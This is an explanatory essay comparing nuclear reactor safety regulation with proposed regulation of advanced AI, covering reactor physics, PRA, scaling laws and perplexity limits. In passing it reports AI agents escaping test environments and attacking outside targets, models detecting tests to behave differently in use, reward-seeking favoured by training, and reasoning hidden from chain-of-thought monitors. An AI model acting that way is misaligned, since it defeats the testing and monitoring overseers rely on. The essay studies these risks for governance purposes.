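# What nuclear reactor safety regulation depends on, and whether advanced AI meets those conditions

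## How reactors are regulated and why AI is said to be different

Nuclear reactor safety regulation is the system of rules, reviews and inspections through which governments try to stop power reactors from harming the public. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs it. Its three main tools are licensing, defense in depth and probabilistic risk assessment. Scholars and former AI company staff have proposed borrowing some or all of them for advanced AI. A common reply is that these tools suit reactors because the physics of reactors is stable, engineers can list the ways they fail, their operators are few and known, and inspectors can visit them. On this view, AI differs in all of these respects, so the tools will not carry over.

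### What a reactor does and how it goes wrong

A power reactor makes heat by splitting atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If exactly one neutron from each split causes another split, the reaction runs at a steady rate. Operators control that rate mostly by sliding rods of neutron-absorbing material in and out of the fuel. Water carries the heat away and makes steam, which drives a turbine.

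Pushing the control rods all the way in stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. Just after shutdown, their decay gives off 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output, or about 200 megawatts in a large plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. The share falls to roughly 1.5 percent after an hour and half a percent after a day. Operators can't switch this heat off, so something has to keep cooling the fuel for days, usually pumps that run on electricity.

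If cooling fails for long enough, the water boils away, the metal tubes around the fuel overheat and the fuel starts to melt. Overheating that destroys part or all of a reactor's fuel is called core damage. The core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. At a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 400 reactors would have one such accident every 25 years on average. Core damage does not always hurt people outside the plant. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the building around it held in nearly all the radioactivity.

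### The three tools

Licensing requires an applicant to show a regulator that a plant is safe enough before anyone may build or run it. The applicant describes the plant in detail and calculates how it would behave in a set of design basis accidents, which are accidents the rules require a plant to withstand, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The regulator's staff check the calculations, ask for more where they doubt them, and attach conditions to the license. They can also suspend the license later.

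Defense in depth means using several successive safety barriers, so that no single failure releases radioactivity. Mary Drouin, a program manager at the NRC, traces the idea to First World War trench warfare and its use in reactor safety to the 1950s in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*. According to a 1957 report by the NRC's predecessor, even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached." Drouin describes four layers. Flood-tight doors and earthquake-resistant buildings keep events from disturbing the reactor, emergency pumps cool the core if something does disturb it, a leak-tight containment building holds in what escapes from the core, and emergency plans protect people if the containment leaks. Within a layer, engineers follow three principles. Redundancy means installing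 several pumps where one would do. Independence means giving each pump its own piping and compartment. Diversity means driving one pump with a motor and another with steam, so that a power cut cannot stop both.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the calculation of how often accidents will happen, by listing accident sequences and combining the probabilities of their steps. Take a plant that loses grid power once in 20 years. It has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and its crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of 20. These are made-up numbers, but the method is the real one:

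0.05 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.05 = 0.000001

That is one core damage accident per million reactor-years from this sequence. Analysts repeat the calculation for thousands of sequences and add up the results to get the plant's core damage frequency. In this sequence, squaring the 0.02 assumes that the two generators fail for unrelated reasons. If a flood or a bad batch of fuel disables both one time in 100, the sequence's frequency is about 26 times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate safety systems.

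Nuclear regulation does not seem to work only for machines that people fully understand. PRA does require analysts to know a plant well enough to quantify its risks, but defense in depth, in Drouin's account, exists because engineers' knowledge is imperfect and unexpected events may still occur.

### How a general-purpose AI model is made

A general-purpose AI system is one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify. It is built on a trained model, which is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. The model takes in text as numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

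No engineer picks those numbers. Training starts from random values. A program feeds the model a passage, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. Then it moves each weight a small step in the better direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size) × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

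The program repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds, it strengthens whatever produced answers that human raters or automatic checks scored highly. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the scoring, but they do not write the behavior, and they learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training.

The deepest contrast between an AI model and a reactor is how little anyone can explain about the model's parts. An engineer can give a valve's purpose, drawing and maker, but nobody can do that for a single weight, and researchers can so far explain only fragments of what large groups of weights do together. The finished model is also a computer file, which anyone who has it can copy. Developers deliberately release some of these files as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose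 models, add software around the weights, such as instructions, filters and connections to other programs, and they can change any of it from one day to the next.

### The comparison in 2026

On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken," an essay by David Robinson. In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). The essay followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had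 escaped test environments and attacked outside targets. Robinson thought such mistakes were typical of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" at the labs, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

Robinson wanted the labs to work as nuclear plants and aviation do, with layers of redundant safeguards and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot end in disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). His proposal combines defense in depth with a way of running an organization. It is not obviously a call for nuclear-style law, although *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) presented it as one. According to a looser summary, *OpenAI safety leader who led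 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), Robinson insisted that regulation and new laws would not be enough.

Robinson favors the comparison between AI and reactors, but he also named two problems that make it harder to apply and that reactor engineers do not have. He argued that the AI industry has failed even to define alignment, the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, let alone achieve it. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which reactor equipment cannot do, and they may behave differently once in use.

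An OpenAI spokesperson responded, "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The same week, as Constantin noted, the company did shelve the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. But OpenAI wrote those tests and made the decision itself, whereas under a licensing system a regulator would have made that decision. The industry was moving away from such a system at the time. After a White House meeting, AI executives said they had committed to self-regulation, with internal controls and outside analysts, instead of government rules. Japan Today described President Trump as vehemently opposed to such rules.

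Cass Sunstein called for government rules in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), three weeks before Robinson's essay appeared. Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, notes that the United States has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an Environmental Protection Agency and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and proposes a counterpart for AI. It would probably have five members. It could investigate companies, demand regular reports from them, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein would like it to be independent of the president, as Congress made the NRC, but thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make that unlikely.

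Sunstein wrote that the commission "might have licensing authority" but added, "This is not clear." He therefore left open the feature that most distinguishes reactor regulation. A licensing agency can withhold a license until the company shows that there isn't a problem. Without that power, an agency that can investigate, fine and issue emergency orders still has to discover a problem before it can act on it.

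Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have little to do with reactors. According to Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the analogy that has won out is with nuclear weapons, and the comparison of nuclear safety with AI safety remains badly under-analyzed. The academic literature has a similar spread. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or policy for lessons about AI, and sorted them by the problem they address:

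- the early years of a transformative technology, such as the failed attempt after 1945 to put atomic energy under international control;
- international security, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, where many works consider a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- domestic safety regulation, which takes in nuclear power along with aviation, medicines and finance.

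Only the works on domestic safety deal directly with licensing, defense in depth and PRA, and Hatz describes these works as relatively new. Their recommendations include risk thresholds that developers set in advance, a single outside body with a clear mandate, mandatory incident reporting, and liability rules modeled on those for nuclear operators. One paper, by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, proposes adopting the principle behind reactor licensing outright and requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a specified level. Hatz finds this group "quite optimistic" that AI safety regulation can build on proven frameworks with some adaptation. Other scholars in the review are more doubtful. Across the review, the same differences recur: AI is intangible software, it advances very fast, private firms dominate it, outsiders struggle to monitor it, and the world agrees less about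 its dangers than it did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against these objections, arguing that it can supply concepts, warn of past failures and make bold proposals thinkable even if the two technologies are not much alike. But this defense does not extend to transferring a policy directly, which does require a close likeness. The optimistic works on domestic safety propose something close to direct transfer, so they depend most on that likeness.

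### The argument and the seven conditions

The case against transfer usually comes in a sentence or two. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Regulation kept severe reactor accidents rare.
2. It did so with licensing, defense in depth and PRA.
3. These tools depend on certain conditions, that is, on features of reactors and of the reactor industry.
4. General-purpose AI lacks some of those conditions.
5. So the tools will not make general-purpose AI comparably safe.

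Critics can dispute this argument at several points. Premise 1 rests on an accident record with few severe accidents, which makes it hard to draw statistical conclusions. Premise 2 has a competing explanation, since owners had their own reasons to avoid melting a plant worth billions of dollars. Premises 3 and 4 depend on what the conditions are, and there are seven to examine. Four come from the usual contrast between reactors and AI: stable physics, failures that engineers can list, few operators and inspectable hardware. The other three come from the inputs that the tools require.

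- Stable physics: fixed laws let engineers calculate how the technology will behave before they build it.
- Listable failure modes: analysts can write down in advance the ways in which it can go wrong.
- Measurable failure rates: records or tests show how often its parts, and the whole, fail.
- Independent barriers: whatever defeats one safeguard usually leaves the others standing.
- A fixed design: the thing the regulator approves is the thing that then runs.
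- Few, identifiable operators: the regulator knows who is running the technology and can hold them to account.
- Inspectable hardware: an inspector can go to a place, look at the equipment and check it against the rules.

Whether the conclusion follows from premises 1 to 4 depends on what "depend" means in premise 3. A tool can depend on a condition in three ways.

Some tools cannot work without a certain condition. PRA, for example, multiplies probabilities together, so it cannot produce a result if nobody can estimate one of them even roughly. If AI lacks such a condition, and nobody can supply it or find a substitute, the argument holds for that tool.

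Sometimes the tool still works without the condition, but less well. Two pumps in a room that might flood are worse than two pumps in separate rooms, but they are still better than one pump, because they guard against an ordinary breakdown. In such cases, the missing condition shows only that the tool would give AI less protection than it gives reactors, and that protection may still be well worth having. People who reject the nuclear comparison often go from saying that a tool would not make AI as safe as reactors to saying that it would not make AI any safer.

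Regulation sometimes helps to create the conditions it depends on. A company that must describe its plant to a regulator before building it has to stop changing the design at some point, so a licensing rule can produce fixed designs. If reactor designs became fixed this way, the lack of fixed designs in AI today is not an objection to licensing AI, because that lack may exist only because nobody has tried licensing.

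The same condition can fit more than one of these relations. For example, PRA requires failure rates, but many of the failure rates that reactor analysts use exist because regulators made operators report breakdowns.

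## Stable physics and behavior that can be calculated in advance

A technology meets this condition if the laws that govern its hazard are known, stay the same between test and use, and connect something an engineer can measure to the damage a regulator wants to prevent. The connection to damage matters because everything obeys physics, including the chips that run an AI model. Reactor regulators could set numerical limits because a few physical relations connect instrument readings to fuel rod failure.

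### What keeps a reactor's power in check

A chain reaction could in principle grow faster than any machine could respond. Most neutrons in a water-cooled reactor cause the next split within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If each generation of neutrons were 0.1 percent larger than the one before, 10,000 generations would multiply power by 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, in one second.

A reactor's power can rise slowly enough to control because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out late, released by the fragments of split atoms on average about 13 seconds after the split. As long as the surplus of neutrons, beyond those needed to keep the reaction steady, stays well below 0.65 percent, the reaction can grow only as these delayed neutrons arrive. With a surplus of 0.1 percent, power takes about half a minute to double. Above 0.65 percent, the reaction can grow without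 the delayed neutrons. Designers therefore know what limit to stay under, and they can calculate how far each control rod moves the reactor toward it.

In most water-cooled reactors, a rise in power also tends to cancel itself. Most of the fuel is uranium-238, which absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. Each extra degree Celsius in the fuel weakens the reaction by roughly 0.003 percent, so about 30 degrees of warming cancel a surplus of 0.1 percent. The water has a similar effect. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, and neutrons slow down by colliding with hydrogen in the water. Water becomes less dense as it heats up, and far less dense when it turns to steam, so fewer neutrons slow down and the reaction weakens. Engineers call this negative temperature feedback, and it works without pumps, electricity or operators.

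Feedback does not reduce decay heat, the heat that the radioactive fragments give off after shutdown. But this heat is unusually easy to predict because it depends on half-lives, which no accident can change. An engineer who knows how long a reactor ran, and at what power, can read its heat output at any time after shutdown from a curve. In a plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the fuel can still boil away about 70 tonnes of water an hour one hour after shutdown. The rate falls to 24 tonnes an hour after a day and about 6 after a month. Engineers use these figures to size the emergency pumps and water tanks.

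### From a physical law to a legal limit

The best-known design basis accident is the large loss-of-coolant accident. The applicant assumes that the biggest pipe in the cooling circuit breaks completely in two, that grid power fails at the same time, and that one important piece of emergency equipment fails too. The applicant then calculates, moment by moment, how hot the fuel gets before emergency cooling takes over.

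The limit on the result comes from chemistry. Thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding, hold the uranium pellets. Hot zirconium reacts with steam:

Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂

The reaction gives off hydrogen and more heat, and the oxygen makes the metal brittle, so cladding that has survived the heat can shatter when cold water reaches it. The original American rules told applicants to calculate the reaction with this formula:

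w² = 33,300,000 × t × exp(−45,500 / (1.987 × T))

Here w is the metal consumed, in milligrams per square centimeter, t is the time in seconds and T is the temperature in kelvins. By this formula, steam on one side of a tube wall a little over half a millimeter thick consumes 17 percent of the wall in about 35 minutes at 1,104°C, in 11 minutes at 1,204°C and in 4 minutes at 1,304°C.

The rules limit the hottest point of the cladding to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and oxidation to 17 percent of the wall thickness. The 17 percent limit was based on laboratory tests in which researchers oxidized pieces of tubing, cooled them and squeezed them to see which ones cracked. A reviewer can therefore check an application against a numerical limit, and researchers have observed what happens to the metal on either side of it.

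The rules also made applicants assume 20 percent more decay heat than the standard curve gave. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, generally relied on such margins to make up for scarce data, short operating experience and weak computers, according to *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's history of safety improvements at American reactors. A margin can make up for missing knowledge only if the regulator knows which direction is dangerous, and for decay heat the danger was obviously in assuming too little.

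### What the calculations left out

The laws of physics were stable, but experts still misjudged what reactors would do. Until 1966 they counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity from even the worst accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how that changed during the review of two planned reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. The reviewers recognized that a molten core in reactors this large might have enough energy to melt through the steel vessel and breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would melt all the way to China. Manufacturers had scaled up a familiar machine until experts could no longer ignore what a molten core might do.

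Some of the AEC's safety advisers wanted stronger containments and more varied, independent safety systems. General Electric, which was building the Dresden reactor, proposed making emergency cooling so redundant that a meltdown would not happen, and designing the containment on the assumption that the cooling worked. The AEC rejected the proposal but came much closer to General Electric's position. An AEC task force endorsed emergency cooling reliable enough to make a meltdown not credible, and the agency shifted its research from molten cores to tests of the cooling systems. Its 1965 draft of the design criteria had required containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that this made reactor safety "'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic.'"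 Engineers could no longer say that the worst accident would harm nobody, and had to argue that it was too unlikely to worry about.

Much now depended on emergency cooling, but it was not clear that it worked. In small-scale experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe before it reached the core. Experts disagreed about how far these results applied to a full-size plant. In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings to settle the criteria for emergency cooling. Wellock reports that opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. Newspapers alleged that it had harassed employees who wanted stricter standards.

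The temperature and oxidation limits that came out of this dispute were strict enough that some manufacturers significantly changed their fuel, and one utility closed an older plant rather than upgrade it. In the late 1970s and 1980s, researchers in Idaho simulated pipe breaks at the Loss of Fluid Test facility, a small working reactor built for the purpose. In the first of these tests with the reactor at power, in December 1978, the cladding peaked at a little over 500°C, far below the limit. The AEC had set the temperature limit about five years before anyone checked the whole calculation on a real reactor. It could do so because researchers could already measure the separate pieces, such as decay heat and the oxidation of zirconium, in a laboratory.

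Chernobyl was a different kind of failure because engineers already knew about the dangerous behavior. The Soviet design used graphite to slow its neutrons, while the cooling water mostly absorbed them. When water boiled away, fewer neutrons were absorbed, power rose, and the extra heat boiled more water. At low power, this effect outweighed the negative feedback from the fuel. The control rods were also flawed. Each had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing section, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, about a meter of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water aside, and for the first few seconds the rod strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core instead of weakening it.

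On April 26, 1986, operators running a low-power test at Chernobyl had pulled out nearly all the control rods. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor. Engineers had observed the rod effect in 1983, while starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania, but nobody had corrected it or made sure that operators understood it. After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the fuel, added absorbers and redesigned the rods, which greatly reduced both problems. Because the physics was stable, people could predict this accident and later fix the design, but nobody acted on the prediction in time.

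### What anyone can calculate about an AI model

An AI model also follows stable laws in a narrow sense. As long as its weights stay the same, it performs the same arithmetic on the same input, in a test or in use. Developers can also run it millions of times at little cost, whereas engineers can't melt down hundreds of reactors as experiments. But an engineer can calculate how fast cladding will oxidize at 1,300°C without heating a reactor to that temperature, while developers generally have to give a model an input to find out how it will respond. Users will send it many inputs that no tester thought of. The problem is worse with models that can detect tests, because the signs of a test are part of the input and the model may respond differently without them.

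Even on inputs that testers do try, a model can answer correctly once and wrongly the next time, because models usually choose each piece of text partly at random from the probabilities they compute. Small changes in wording also shift those probabilities. A benchmark that scores one answer per question measures how well a model usually does, but a safety limit has to hold for its worst answers, just as the 1,204°C limit applies to the hottest point of the cladding rather than the average.

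Prediction works better for whole training runs. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past runs, that relates the computing power, data and size of a model to its loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text. In a well-known version from 2020:

loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

By this formula, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Developers fit such curves to small training runs and use them to plan large ones, because the curves let them estimate roughly how well a model will predict text before they train it. Scaling laws are the nearest thing in AI to the decay heat curve, but they have a weaker basis. The decay heat curve follows from half-lives that physicists can measure separately, while a scaling law is a pattern in the results of particular training methods, and a better method changes the curve.

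Loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. It averages over all the text in a test set, and the few places that require a skill such as spotting a flaw in a program hardly affect the average. Even a multiple-choice score depends both on the probability the model gives to the right answer and on how it spreads the rest among the wrong ones.

And loss describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a program strengthens whatever behavior scored well, has had no comparable theory. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a first attempt at one. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, which most arguments have so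 far described only qualitatively. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward for its own sake is such a strategy, so a developer who varies the training tasks to make a model more broadly useful may also make it more likely to pursue a high score for its own sake.

This tells a developer which way a change in training will shift a model's behavior. It resembles knowing the sign of a reactor's temperature feedback, the kind of knowledge that designers of the Chernobyl-type reactor should have taken more seriously. To set a limit, a regulator would also have to know how strong a trait becomes in the finished model and how often the trait leads to harm.

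### Perplexity as a safety limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist put forward a number that might carry a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should adopt perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss, as a shared metric for safety standards. Its logarithm is an average over the pieces of text, or tokens, in a test set:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

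*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on predicting the next token, where lower is better, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model at 0.76.

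Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written-out reasoning. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

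A perplexity limit looks like the cladding rule in form, since it sets a value that a measurable quantity may not cross. Measuring perplexity has problems, but they seem solvable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a direct comparison misleading. Researchers can correct for that, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. OpenAI took its figures from a small set of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the resulting graph is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

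If the graph is right, progress has become much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. This is consistent with scaling laws, which predict loss from a training run's resources and methods, not its date. But a regulator who had planned around the old trend would have had far less time than expected.

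The proposal is weakest in linking the number to damage. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what abilities would appear at 0.68 to 0.70, a range he extrapolated from recent progress, and that developers may not be testing for them today. Laboratory tests on oxidized tubing provided a basis for the 17 percent limit, but nobody has done equivalent work for perplexity. The closest finding is about oversight. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, reports that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their reasoning out.

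Models can also become much more capable while their perplexity stays the same. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how general this is on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Together, perplexity and release date quite accurately predicted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for frontier developers, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed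 of progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling law paper, replied to OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

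As an example of crude gaming, Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might not be able to tell whether a new training objective or an odd choice of data was meant to game the measure.

The most serious difference from the cladding rule seems to be that a limit on perplexity could change how perplexity relates to ability. That relation comes from models whose developers had every reason to push perplexity down, and a limit would give them a reason to keep it up. A reactor company can also exploit weak spots in a rule, for instance by choosing a computer model that gives favorable results, but zirconium oxidizes at the same rate whatever limit the regulator sets.

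A calculated cladding temperature under 1,204°C is good evidence that the fuel will survive the particular accident analyzed, but keeping a model above 0.70 provides no comparable evidence about what the model can or will do. Perplexity limits could still slow development, which Larsen and colleagues consider reason enough to favor them. But they warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods during the pause, and that a company that later broke or outgrew the limit could catch up very quickly.

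## Failure modes that can be listed in advance

The cladding limit shows whether fuel should survive a particular accident, but analysts first have to decide which accidents to calculate. A technology meets this condition if analysts can list in advance the ways it might fail, and can give good reasons to think that any they omit add little to the risk. No list can be complete, so those reasons matter more than its length.

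Reactor regulators have used two kinds of accident list. Licensing relies on a short list of design basis accidents, which experts chose largely by judgment. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) needs a much longer list because it adds up the risks of the accidents listed, so leaving any out makes the total too low.

### From a list of events to a frequency

PRA starts with initiating events, which disturb a running plant and force it to shut down. Examples include a burst pipe, a failed pump and a lost connection to the grid. Analysts estimate how often each happens per reactor-year.

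For each initiating event, analysts then draw an event tree, which runs forward in time. The tree forks at every safety system that has to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Ten systems in a row could give 1,024 paths, though they can stop following a branch once the plant is safe. The paths that end in core damage are the accident sequences.

To put the earlier blackout example into this form, suppose that a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year and that each of its two backup diesels fails with probability 0.03. If both fail, the crew is too late in restoring power with probability 0.2. These numbers are again only illustrative. If the diesels fail independently, the tree has three endings:

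| After the grid fails | Calculation | Times per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel runs | 0.05 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.03) | 0.049955 |
| Both diesels fail, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.8 | 0.000036 |
| Both diesels fail, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.2 | 0.000009 |

The last ending is core damage, with a frequency of 9 in a million per year.

The probabilities at the forks come from fault trees. A fault tree runs backward, from the failure of a system to the smaller failures that could cause it. Two kinds of gate connect them. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate needs just one. For independent events A and B:

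AND: P = P(A) × P(B)

OR: P = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Say that a diesel fails if its starter fails (0.01) or its cooling fails (0.02), which together make roughly 0.03. The plant loses emergency power if both diesels fail. Analysts now look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the failure at the top of the tree. There are four: both starters, both cooling systems, and the starter of either diesel with the cooling of the other. Analysts multiply the probabilities within each set and add up the results:

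probability of system failure ≈ sum over minimal cut sets of (product of the probabilities in the set)

(0.01 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 0.02) + (0.01 × 0.02) + (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0009

According to PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a help page for reliability software, this shortcut is acceptable for small probabilities but can give totals above 1 for large ones. As a formula, the total for the whole plant is:

core damage frequency ≈ sum over initiating events of (events per reactor-year × probability that the event leads to core damage)

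A real plant has far too many cut sets to find by hand, so analysts use programs such as SAPHIRE. But no program can find a failure that nobody put into the tree. Suppose that both diesels draw fuel through a single valve, that somebody leaves it shut one time in 1,000, and that the analyst never noticed it. The shut valve is a fifth cut set, with only one member. It raises the probability of losing emergency power from 0.0009 to 0.0019 and the frequency of core damage from 9 to 19 in a million, so the analyst's estimates are less than half the true values even though the arithmetic is right.

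### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

In 1953, General Electric tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster, as Bartel (2016) describes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. The company's head of statistics at Hanford, where government reactors made plutonium for weapons, proposed to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, study each link separately and combine the results. Eight months later the company realized it could not get realistic answers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and the failure data did not suit the statistical method. The statisticians and engineers also did not know each other's fields.

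In the mid-1960s, a contractor for the AEC estimated the rate of catastrophic accidents at between one in 100 million years and one in 10 quadrillion years. At the lower rate, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC sensibly did not use these figures. It recognized that much of the error came from the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

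Meanwhile, engineers on the Minuteman missile program had been using fault trees, and the nuclear industry adopted them. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see an unpublished AEC report on the consequences of reactor accidents. The AEC refused but promised a new study, which it started in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Rasmussen warned at the outset that the results might be quite inaccurate, because he was not sure there was enough data.

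The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. Sixty people worked on it, and it cost about $4 million. They analyzed two plants in detail and estimated the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction (one in 4,000 to one in 100,000).

Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove it had included every accident sequence that mattered. But it gave three reasons to think it had missed nothing large. It had identified all the significant sources of radioactivity at a plant, a large release could happen only if the fuel melted, and engineers knew the physical processes that could melt it. The team could therefore work backward from melting fuel. Fuel melts only if it makes more heat than the coolant carries away, either because the coolant has escaped or because a plant that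 needs to shut down fails to stop the chain reaction or remove the decay heat. The list was manageable because the physics was stable and thousands of different breakdowns could hurt people outside the plant only by leading to one of these few conditions.

The study also changed engineers' view of which accidents mattered. Design reviews had concentrated on the sudden break of the largest pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk. The largest single contributor in one of the two plants was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. Within three years, the problem had been addressed at the reactors that had it.

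Critics in Congress and elsewhere thought the NRC was treating the study as proof that reactors were safe. In 1977 the agency appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it much more. They could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the factor of five understated the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common-cause failure. They also objected to the two-way forks in the trees, because a valve that should be open or shut sometimes leaks, and fires vary in size.

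The group wrote that nobody could construct a mathematically complete set of trees, since a real plant has perhaps billions of possible paths. It judged completeness by whether analysts could show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted." The group counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more, so omissions become serious once they add as much risk as everything on the list.

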